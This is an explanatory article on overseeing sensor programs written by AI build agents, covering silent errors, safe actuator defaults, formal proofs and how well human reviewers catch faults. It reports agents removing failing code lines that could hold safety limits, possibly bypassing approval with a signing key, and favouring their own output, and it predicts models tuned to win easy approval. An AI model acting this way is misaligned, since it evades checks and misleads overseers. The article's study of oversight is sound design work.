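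How the owner recorded a lesson affected whether the fault returned. After a missing import broke one script, the owner repaired only that script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others. When the owner wrote an automatic scan for a fault, that fault did not return by the end of the study.

This suggests that the first failure of each kind will usually get through. A company with thousands of identical patches can use one customer's failure to add a check for all the others, but someone using a program that a build agent wrote just for them has no other users' failures to learn from.

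### Automating the reader

Reading the output had worked best, so the owner tried to automate it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a daily check in two stages. The system first uses five fixed rules to check a digest for signs such as error codes. If a rule matches, a language model judges the text, and the system ignores any evidence that the model cannot quote word for word.

In tests on past incidents, the rules caught all six known patterns and raised no false alarms on four clean examples, but they caught none of four new patterns. Of the 24 incidents in the expanded collection, 16 had left no trace in any text sent to the owner, so nothing that reads only that text could have found them. The check raised no alarms during 12 days of live use in which it was able to, so Wu reports its live precision as undefined.

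During its development, the automated reader produced ten silent failures of its own. In one, the model saw only the beginning and end of a long text and reported that the text was cut off. In another, the live version did nothing.

For a sensor program, the fixed rules would be numeric limits, such as the largest plausible change in resting pulse from one week to the next. They would share the main weakness of Wu's rules, which is that they are based on failures someone has already seen.

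### Programs that the agent rewrites while in use

If conditions keep changing, the agent could change the program to match, as LEI, a Raspberry Pi system by Dehury and colleagues, aims to do. The device sends a sample of recent readings to a language model on a server, along with a description of the sensors, the purpose of the analysis, the device's free memory and processing power, and a list of earlier tasks. The model proposes new analyses and writes a short program for each. The device then runs each program on the sample, and the model gets up to two attempts to repair one that fails. Programs that pass go into a store, and a scheduler runs them when the device has capacity.

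The team tested eight small open models ten times on each of four environmental datasets. On the wind data, deepseek-coder proposed 50 tasks and wrote programs for 48, of which 31 passed the check. The highest pass rates on the four datasets ranged from 60% to 73%. Nearly all the programs that passed also ran on the full data. Dehury and colleagues take this as evidence that the check removes faulty code, though it shows only that the programs did not crash.

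The experiments also did not test adaptation. The readings came from online weather services, and the team reports no run in which a sensor aged, failed or changed its format partway through.

In the published sample of air-quality data, four consecutive rows, ten minutes apart, have identical values for all eight pollutants, down to the second decimal place. The service had probably not updated its figures yet, but a frozen sensor would produce the same pattern. A freshness check that reads only the timestamps would pass all four rows, so it should also look for values that stay the same.

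Each rewrite of the program can shift the results, just as a vendor's update can. Before switching to the new version, the harness should run both versions on the same stored readings and show how the results differ. It should also record the program's version with each result and keep the old version so the owner can go back to it.

In *LLMind 2.0* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each program lasts for only one command. A central model splits a request, such as finding free space on warehouse shelves, into plain-language instructions. A small model on each robot or Wi-Fi device picks a suitable function from that device's manual, extracts the values it needs and writes the code. Each small model has to handle only one manual, which makes the coding easier. Time limits prevent one unresponsive device from blocking the rest, but they cannot detect a device that promptly does the wrong thing.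 There is also little chance to test such short-lived code at length, so limits on its behavior have to be enforced outside the code.

### Rules that work against each other

A program that controls actuators can do harm even if each of its rules is sensible. Suppose one rule turns on the air conditioning above 30°C and sets it to 24°C, and another turns on the heater below 25°C. On a hot day, the air conditioning cools the room to below 25°C, and the heater turns on.

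This example comes from Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoIoT*, which describes a system that writes smart-home rules and looks for such conflicts before installing them. (AutoIOT, which writes sensor-analysis programs, is a different system.) AutoIoT looks for four types:

- **State conflict:** two rules put one device into incompatible states, such as a lamp that one rule turns off when nobody moves and another turns on at 20:00.
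- **Environment conflict:** two rules push the surroundings in opposite directions, such as a heater that comes on in the cold and a window that opens when the air is humid.
- **State cascade:** one rule's result triggers another, such as a light that comes on and thereby switches off a speaker.
- **State-environment cascade:** one rule's result and the surroundings together trigger another, as with the air conditioning and the heater.

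The system describes each rule as a change of state:

if T(S, E) = 1, then S → S′

S is the state of the devices before the rule runs, S′ is their state afterwards, and E is the sensor readings. T equals 1 when the rule's conditions hold. The model also needs a list of pairs of states that must never occur together.

In one example, a home's heater is off and its window is closed when the sensors report 3°C and 85% humidity. The heater rule turns the heater on, and the window rule then opens the window. If "heater on, window open" is on the forbidden list, the search has found a conflict. AutoIoT does this search with Maude, a language for describing and exploring such systems. If Maude finds a conflict, a language model rewrites the rules. Otherwise, AutoIoT treats them as free of conflicts.

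At first, the language models made many syntax errors in Maude, so Cheng and colleagues had them fill in a simple Python template with the devices, the changes of state and the starting point. Ordinary code then converts the template into Maude. The search takes milliseconds. The evaluation mainly measures running times like this, and the paper reports no test of how many planted conflicts the system finds.

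### What the proof assumes

Maude checks a model of the home that a language model wrote. If that model of the home leaves out a device, a state change or a forbidden pair, the search cannot find conflicts that depend on it. The search also does not check whether sensor readings are accurate, so a proof about the rules cannot reveal that a thermometer has drifted by a degree or is stuck on an old reading.

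The paper's own example shows that rules can be conflict-free and still not make sense. Qwen2.5 wrote ten rules for a home with ten devices, and Maude found no conflict among them. One rule turns on a ceiling light when the room gets too hot, and another turns on the same light when the air is too dry. A third turns off the desk lamp in the living room when a sensor in the bedroom detects nobody, so anyone reading at the desk would lose the light when the bedroom was empty.

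Another rule makes the same desk lamp brighter when the door sensor is triggered. If someone opens the door while the bedroom is empty, one rule switches the lamp off and the other brightens it, which looks like a state conflict. The search may have missed it because the paper's example of forbidden pairs for a lamp includes "on" with "off" and "low" with "high", but not "off" with "high".

The formal check is still worthwhile because it can examine combinations of rules that a person would overlook. The program also needs a check that its rules make sense and, while it runs, a check that the readings are current.

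### Stale readings and safe defaults

An old sensor reading does more damage when a program uses it to control a device than when it is only displayed. Suppose a garden program opens a valve for ten minutes every hour while soil moisture is below 20%. The sensor reports 15%, and then its battery dies. If the program keeps using the last value, it waters the garden for four hours a day until someone notices, even though the rule is correct and conflicts with no other.

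To prevent this, the program should act only on a recent reading, say less than 90 minutes old, and otherwise close the valve and tell the owner. It has to calculate the reading's age from the time of measurement, because the time the program fetched the value is always recent. A daily limit on watering, such as 30 minutes, should also apply whatever the sensor reports. This would limit the damage from a sensor that is stuck at 15% but still sends new timestamps.

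The request has to state a *safe default* for each actuator, which is the state it takes when the program's data may be unreliable. Off is usually safe for a pump or an irrigation valve. A heater that switches off in January may let the pipes freeze, so it should fall back to a low fixed temperature controlled by its own mechanical thermostat. A door lock must let people out in a fire but should also keep strangers from getting in. The program cannot work out these priorities from the sensor readings.

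These limits should be in the harness or the device's own firmware, where the build agent cannot edit them. Otherwise, an agent that repairs a crash by removing the failing line, as Wactorz did with the division by zero, could remove the daily water limit in the same way. Some actions, such as unlocking a door, may also need a person's approval each time.

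## Where a human check is worth its cost

Asking a person before a door unlocks is easy to justify, because it happens rarely, the person understands the question and a mistake could let in a stranger. It is harder to justify asking about decisions inside a sensor program. Stopping for a human check there is worthwhile only if some errors leave no trace in the data, automated checks miss some of those errors, a person can supply the missing fact, and the harm avoided outweighs the disruption of stopping.

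### What the data cannot reveal

An agent can't tell from the spacing of the R-peaks alone whether the chest patch takes 200 or 250 readings a second, but a capable one could find out in other ways. Mains electricity often leaves a faint hum in an ECG. Where the mains runs at 50 cycles a second, the hum repeats every four readings if the patch takes 200 a second and every five if it takes 250. The agent could also check the patch's documentation or the length of the recording.

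The agent cannot work out other facts from the readings alone, such as which nights a wearer meant by "last week" or whether a heating program's only thermometer has drifted. The first premise therefore holds, but for fewer errors than one might expect. The agent should search the file, the manual and the device before asking a person.

### What automated checks miss

Automated tools are good at finding faults in the code itself. Shen and colleagues ran a standard code scanner on AutoIOT's programs after each improvement round. The scanner found several bugs and one security problem in the early versions, and AutoIOT fixed them all without help.

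A wrong sampling rate is a *logic bug*, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The company's researchers tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best.

In one promising method, an agent works out general properties that a program should have, then tests whether they hold for many inputs. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used this method in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* to find bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, libraries that sensor programs often use. The researchers still checked the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them.

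The agent could sensibly test the heartbeat program by dropping every second reading, halving the sampling rate to match, and checking that the pulse stays the same. The program that wrongly assumes 250 readings a second passes this test. The peaks are now 100 readings apart and the assumed rate is 125 a second, so the program still calculates 0.8 seconds between beats and a pulse of 75. The test misses the error because it only checks that the program is consistent with its assumed rate.

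Having the agent review its own work may not replace a human check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models also preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer with that bias would tend to approve its own program. The tasks did not involve sensor software, so this evidence is indirect, but it fits the earlier finding that an agent often misreads a request the same way every time. A different model might be less biased, although it could misread the request in the same way.

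### What a person can add

AutoIOT offers the most direct evidence on human help with sensor programs. Shen and colleagues compared five levels of user involvement:

1. The user gives no help.
2. The user supplies background knowledge.
3. The user names the algorithms to use.
4. The user helps to debug the program.
5. The user decides how to change the algorithm between improvement rounds.

In the AutoIOT paper, accuracy rose when users chose the algorithms, and rose further as they became more involved. The work also took much longer, because the model kept revising the program until the user was satisfied. Users helped partly by correcting the agent's web searches, which tended to return popular, general algorithms instead of those suited to the task. The paper also reports that AutoIOT cannot always fix its own bugs, in which case a person has to step in.

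This result supports intervention points less strongly than it appears to. The agent ran on GPT-4, and newer models need less help with debugging and choosing an algorithm. More involvement also meant more revisions, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain. Most importantly, the researchers measured accuracy against ground truth. Raising that visible score shows that experts know good algorithms, but it doesn't show that they would notice an error the score hides.

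The right person to check for a hidden error depends on which fact is missing. Only the wearer knows which week they meant, while the manufacturer knows the sampling rate, which the wearer may not. Sometimes nobody knows the fact, as when a thermometer has drifted, and someone has to take a measurement. This can be quick and require no knowledge of code. For example, a wearer who counts 30 beats at the wrist in half a minute has a pulse of 60, so something is wrong if the program reports 75 for the same half-minute.

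### The case for fewer stops

People are slow compared with agents. AutoIOT built a heartbeat program in 25 minutes. If it had stopped for a human check at six in the evening and the owner had replied at nine the next morning, the 15-hour wait would have been 36 times as long as the work.

How much the wait for human approval matters depends on what happens in the meantime. A new program that will run for years can start a day late, and the agent can often do other parts of the job while it waits. A repair is more urgent if the wearer has no heart monitoring until someone approves it. In that case, the harness should have a safe fallback, such as the previous version with a warning that its results may be wrong.

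Models are also improving quickly. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. A human check that made sense for GPT-4 may waste time with a current model, so teams should measure how often each check catches a problem and remove those that almost never do.

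### Proofs in place of code review

A *machine-checked proof* is already a better alternative to some of the reviewer's work. It shows that a statement about a program follows from stated definitions and assumptions. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a language model wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would therefore rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

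Until recently, such proofs took too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library many generated inputs to try to crash it, and turned each test into a statement that no input could crash the library.

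The guarantees cover only 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a modelled chip and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, they are far stronger than a reviewer's approval. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

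Sensor programs could benefit from such proofs. Firmware in C is prone to memory errors, which a proof could rule out for every possible recording. Proofs are even more useful for actuators, because they can cover every sensor reading, including false ones. For example, a theorem could guarantee that the garden valve never stays open for more than 30 minutes a day whatever the moisture sensor reports, so the limit would hold even if the sensor's battery died. The theorem would still assume that the clock is right and that the valve closes on command.

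A proof cannot show what a reading means. Suppose Claude proves that the heartbeat program always computes

pulse = 60 × f / d

Here f is the number of readings a second and d is the number of readings between two beats. With f = 250 and d = 200, the calculated pulse is 75 beats a minute, but the wearer's actual pulse is 60. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but the value of f is an assumption, and the proof checker cannot compare it with the patch's actual rate.

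Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe two such gaps. The first is between the program and the formal model of it. They cite a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the actual code. The second gap is between the formal statement and what the user wanted. In one of their examples, an AI model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, a theorem about the chest patch that begins "if the patch takes 250 readings a second" would guarantee nothing about a patch that takes 200.

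Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it takes, but other projects support them. The blog kirancodes.me describes how ten agents built a version of zlib, a common compression library, and proved it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code. The tests did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover.

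With proofs, people have less code to read but still have to check the definitions. Vaughan (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote security software and its proofs. The human supervisor wrote neither, but gave direction and compared the specifications with published standards. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing the definitions and theorem statements for people to audit took more human effort than the proofs did.

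The security software and zlib can both be checked against published standards. But someone has to supply the sampling rate of one person's sensor patch and what that person meant by "last week", because no standard contains these facts.

### When a check pays for itself

The last premise, that the harm exceeds the delay, depends on the numbers. A check is worthwhile if

p × c × L > C

where p is the probability that the program has an error, c is the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, L is the loss that a missed error would cause, and C is the cost of the check, including any delay.

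In the RADAR audit, about 28% of delivered answers were silently wrong. If a $50 review catches half of these errors, it is worth its cost only when an error would cause a loss of more than $50 / (0.28 × 0.5), or about $357. Review is therefore worthwhile for software that could miss a heart problem, but not for software that sometimes leaves a lamp on.

The result depends heavily on the error rate, which nobody has measured for current sensor programs. If only 5% have an error, a review is worth its cost only when the loss exceeds $2,000. Reviewers may also reject sound programs. Suppose they reject 10% of them, and each mistake causes $100 of unnecessary work. At the 28% error rate, this adds 0.72 × 0.1 × $100, or $7.20, to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold to about $409.

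Asking a person a narrow question costs much less than a full review. Confirming the sampling rate, for example, might take a minute and cost $1. If the agent's figure is wrong 5% of the time and the person catches 80% of those mistakes, the check is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than $25.

A review is worth more when a program is copied to many devices, because it protects all of them. With 1,000 identical patches, the same $50 review is worthwhile if an error costs each wearer more than 36 cents. If the error affects only the 2% of wearers with an unusual heartbeat, it must cost each of those 20 people more than about $18 to justify the review.

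Build agents can undo this advantage by writing a different program for every owner. Reviewing a thousand programs separately costs $50,000, and the threshold for each remains $357. The programs may still share some facts, such as the patch's sampling rate, which an engineer can confirm once and the harness can supply to every program written for that patch model.

### Too many false alarms

An automated checker could save money by choosing which programs a person reviews. In the silent API fault study, Dip and colleagues used a language model as a judge. When given the results of their consistency checks, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the clean ones.

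If faults were rare, most of the judge's flags would be wrong, as with the auditor of machine-learning decisions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs (5%) are faulty. The judge would flag about 41 of them and about 132 of the 950 clean runs, so only 24% of its flags would be correct. If half of all runs were faulty, 86% of its flags would be correct.

The flags can still make human review more efficient. This table assumes a $50 review that catches half of the faults:

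| Runs sent to a person | Number reviewed | Share that are faulty | Loss at which a review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5% | $2,000 |
| Flagged | 173 | 24% | $420 |
| Not flagged | 827 | 1.1% | $9,400 |

Reviewing only the flagged runs costs about $8,700 instead of $50,000 and finds about 21 faults instead of 25. It cannot find the nine faulty runs that the judge missed. The calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive when three out of four alarms are false.

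A checker that blocks results without human review needs a much lower false-alarm rate. Dip and colleagues let a check block a result only if its estimated false-alarm rate was at most 1%. At a 1% rate, with 5% of runs faulty and the same 82.4% detection rate, about 81% of blocked results would be faulty.

### Systems that stop to ask

Some systems already divide the work between the agent and the user. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui, 2026) describes DDAP, which helps scientists without AI expertise build machine-learning programs. Its four stages are defining the problem, describing the available computers, designing the program and writing the code. Each stage produces a stored document, which later stages use together with the user's answers. In the first stage, DDAP asks about the goal, the data and any constraints, adapting its questions to the scientist's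 field and experience.

DDAP's programs were competitive with expert-built ones on several tasks from business, biology and health, but less so at grouping texts by topic. This comparison with experts doesn't show how much the user's answers contributed. Even so, a reviewer can use the stored documents to see what the user said about the data and which later choices depend on it.

In *mixed-initiative* designs, the user and the system both propose ideas. Adnan, Miryala and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dynamic IoT Systems Generation through Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, built one for visitors to Hyderabad, where sensors measure crowds, air quality and water quality. A tourist might say they have three hours to explore the old city. The system first gathers context, such as the weather and the tourist's interests. It then suggests activities and asks about preferences, and finally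 proposes a set of services for the tourist to confirm. If the tourist rejects the proposal, the system goes back to gathering context.

If the city has suitable data but no matching service, a language model writes one. The tourist may have approved a crowd monitor for historical sites without approving the rule that decides which sensor readings count as "crowded". The human check therefore needs separate questions about what the program is for and what its data mean.

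### Where to put the stops

**The meaning of the request** is the first thing to check, because only the person who wants the result can judge it. A technical specification is of little use to them, so the agent can calculate the answer under each interpretation, for example "6 hours 50 minutes over the last seven nights, or 7 hours 10 from Monday to Sunday". The harness can block any attempt to write the program until that person has chosen. The harness cannot guarantee that the agent noticed the ambiguity, so it should always require certain details, such as the period, the device and how to handle gaps.

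If the agent can stop for only one human check, the best thing to check is **the meaning of the data**, because the questions are quick to answer and later tests may share the same false assumption. The person should see a short list of the sampling rate, units, time zone, sensor position and code for missing values, with each item marked as coming from the file, the manual or a guess. Someone who knows the device can settle most of the guesses, while the wearer can say where the sensor sits on their body. The harness can enforce this check by blocking the agent while any item is still a guess. It should also pass the confirmed values to the program as settings, so that the agent cannot write a different sampling rate into the code.

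**The test split** needs a decision about who will use the program. An owner can say whether it is only for them or also for people whose data isn't available. Someone with statistical training should turn that answer into a rule, such as splitting the data by person. The harness can then make the split and hide the test data. A company that builds many programs for the same purpose needs to make this decision only once, so a person doesn't have to approve each split.

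Before **the first installation**, the person should see how the program behaves on the real device. For the chest patch, that means comparing the reported pulse with a count at the wrist and checking that an alarm arrives when an electrode comes off. The wearer can judge both, although a clinician should decide whether the accuracy is good enough for medical use. The program should first be installed on one device, or a few, before it goes to thousands. To make the agent wait for this check, the harness must keep the installation password or signing key away from it, because an agent with a command line and the key could install the program without using the approved tool.

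**Permission to act physically** should usually cover limits rather than single actions. A valve that opens every hour would need 8,760 approvals a year, which would cost $4,380 at half a minute each and $60 an hour. It makes more sense to approve the daily water limit and the safe default once, and to keep individual approval for rare actions such as unlocking a door. For those, the person needs to see the proposed action, the sensor reading that prompted it and how old that reading is. The people affected should decide, with an installer's advice where frost, gas or fire is a risk. The device's firmware can enforce the limits and the stop even if the build agent has changed everything else.

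**Later rewrites** would take a lot of human time if each one needed a full review. At $50 a week, reviewing one program would cost $2,600 a year. The harness can instead compare the old and new versions on stored readings and stop for review only when a rewrite changes the results by more than an agreed amount, removes a test or touches an actuator. The owner then sees both results side by side for the affected days, along with any confirmed requirement that no longer has a test. An owner can often judge whether last Tuesday's pulse was really 75, but a change to the code that detects beats needs review by someone who understands the signal. Stored readings may not include the situation in which the two versions differ, so the harness should also compare them on recordings of known problems, such as a loose electrode.

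## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The calculation that a $50 review is worthwhile when the loss exceeds $357 assumed that the reviewer catches half of the errors. In a recent experiment with short programming tasks, people caught 39%, which would raise the threshold to about $453.

Psychologists already had reasons to expect a low figure. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to step in when the machine fails, but takes away the practice they need to do so. Later research found that people watch a reliable system less closely and often follow its advice even when it is wrong, a tendency known as *automation bias*.

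### How many errors people find

The 39% comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made a supplied check fail in two others, and contained a silent error that the check missed in the remaining two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

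Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain the misses. But the extra work was often too general. In 23 cases, they only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 35 cases, their tests exposed the error, but they didn't recognise it in five of those and recognised it but failed to fix it in another four.

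In one task, the agent's code had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge gave the right total. Only a test that included a refund could expose the error, such as one with a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the heartbeat program on the same recording would not reveal an error either, because it reports 75 every time.

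Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed.

Participants seemed more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors in the task right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the drop is only suggestive. The overall fix rate of 39% also depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

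*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested a narrower skill, judging whether an assertion is correct. An *assertion* is a statement of what must be true at some point in a program, for instance that the time between two beats is above zero. The 86 Python programmers judged 74% of correct assertions correctly but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. This is a problem for machine-checked proofs too, because people still have to judge similar statements.

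### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

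- **Control in advance.** They wrote standing instructions for the agent and listed actions it must not take, such as deleting certain files.
- **Planning together.** They revised the agent's plan, split the task into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves.
- **Monitoring during the work.** They rarely did this, and then usually only glanced at the agent's log.
- **Review afterwards.** They compared the old and new code, ran tests and asked for corrections. They talked about this more than any other kind.

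Developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. There was also a lot of code, and each correction could alter other parts of the program, so they felt they had to review everything again.

Many of them therefore took a shortcut and treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, since a test report is quicker to read than the program. One argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests. That could work if someone who knows the patch writes the tests instead of the agent.

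Some developers trusted the plan to describe accurately what the agent had done. Others trusted the agent most where they knew least, including one who released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. A third shortcut was to give two agents the same task and feel reassured if they agreed, although both can misread a request in the same way.

One developer, however, read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. The interviews cannot show how many errors either approach lets through, because they record only what developers say they do. The developers were also skilled and worked at a well-funded company, so a device owner would probably find reviewing code harder.

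### Approving one command after another

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, and users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the acceptance rate at 93%, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But about half of the active users of the command-line version had also created rules that let some commands run without approval.

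To measure how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss because it fits decades of research on attention. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out that the automated check let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic warns that the check does not replace careful human review of critical systems.

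*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. When a second agent reviewed those 720 instead, it approved 713 and rejected seven, and the work stopped for a person only three times.

Users seem to take plans more seriously than commands. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those users may have changed their minds, so this is not the share of errors they caught, but it suggests that people engage more with a question about what they want than with a request to run a command they may not understand.

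### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can review them.
2. The person falls back on quick judgements, such as trusting a fluent summary.
3. With less practice, the person loses the skills that careful review requires.
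4. If developers train the next model on user approvals, it learns to produce work that people approve easily, whether or not it is right.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. The developer interviews support both, although Passi co-wrote that study too. The experiments with planted errors are also consistent with both steps.

For the third step, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on studies of other activities, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a more relevant experiment, in which coding agents helped people finish a first programming task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. These results show a loss of understanding of one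 program, but they don't show a lasting loss of skill.

The fourth step is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop and do not measure it.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through many steps. The second is that better explanations would help. They agree, but say explanations won't help with fatigue and that people often trust them without reading closely. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, which they doubt, partly because different users want conflicting things.

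### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Some slow reviewers down, for example by having them write their own answer before they see the agent's. Others reduce the number of decisions or group related ones together. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, have staff regularly do the task without AI, schedule breaks, and make sure nobody approves work they benefit from. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Most of these measures suit a company better than an individual with one chest patch.

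*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested one way of slowing people down. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to say how the result would change if one step were different, and a third group did both.

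The questions about assumptions worked best, reducing the acceptance of faulty work without adding to the mental effort. Combining them with the "what if" questions brought no further benefit. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. For the heartbeat program, a question about assumptions might be "This plan assumes 250 readings a second. Where does that number come from?"

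*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, had less encouraging results. It tested a review screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with the screen, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the results suggest that displaying an assumption may help less than making the reviewer answer a question about it.

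### When the operator cannot read the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman without formal software training who used coding agents to build and run software for a healthcare practice. The software handled scheduling and payroll and helped with clinical notes. They interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account with six months of project records.

She let agents write the code and do most of the technical review. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, checked each change. The change then went to *staging*, a private copy of the system where she could try it out. Only she could release it to the live system, and the agents had no access to live data.

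Staging worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. It could not show her whether a backup was usable, and the software that was supposed to tell her failed in several ways:

- Some backup monitors confirmed that certain steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks did not count against it.
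- A monitor mistook a long job for a failed one and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

Suppose 100 checks should run, but 20 never start and 76 of the other 80 pass. The report would show a pass rate of 95%, when only 76% of the planned checks had passed. A sensor program makes the same mistake if it calculates reliability only from the hours when the sensor was working.

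The operator came to say, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and had faults deliberately recreated to confirm that the tests caught them. Her checks eventually covered 69 of 84 items from external security standards, although coverage alone does not show that the system was secure.

This is a single case, and the study did not measure whether her method reduced errors. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same errors. Hidden functions should be tested by using them, for instance by restoring a file from a backup.

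### What a programmer, a nurse and an owner can judge

A **programmer** can judge whether the code follows the specification, how it handles gaps in the data, and whether the tests could fail at all. They can see that the program assumes 250 readings a second, but they need the sensor patch's documentation to know this is wrong. They usually cannot say whether a sudden drop in pulse is plausible for a particular patient.

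A **domain expert** knows how the thing being measured behaves. A nurse can judge whether a pulse fits a patient's condition and whether an alarm would come in time to be useful. A building engineer would notice a room that appears to cool by five degrees in a minute. Neither could tell that the training and test data included the same people from a high accuracy score alone.

The owner knows when they slept, where they wore the patch and whether they went for a run, so they can notice without any training that the program missed a walk. But they cannot judge how it would handle a heart rhythm they have never had.

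In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a study of agents running X-ray experiments, the agents often found problems through code and log files, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Across three experiments, the human caught someone else's error in 8% to 18% of all corrections. The human also made mistakes. Once they said that no data had arrived yet, and the lead agent corrected them using the files on disk.

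Understanding the task may matter more than being a programmer for success with a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time by a strict measure, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Across all sessions, users with little understanding of the task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least a moderate understanding.

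But a language model judged success from the transcripts, using evidence such as passed tests or a satisfied user, so a program that reports 75 instead of 60 could count as a success. The study is therefore much better evidence of who gets an agent to finish a job than of who notices a silent failure.

### Testing a program against a known event

An owner can test a sensor program without reading code by creating an event for which they know the correct count. They should write down that count before looking at the program's, so that the program's number doesn't influence their own.

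| What the owner does | Correct result | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Walks 500 counted steps with both phone and watch | About 500 more steps | About 1,000: the program counts both devices |
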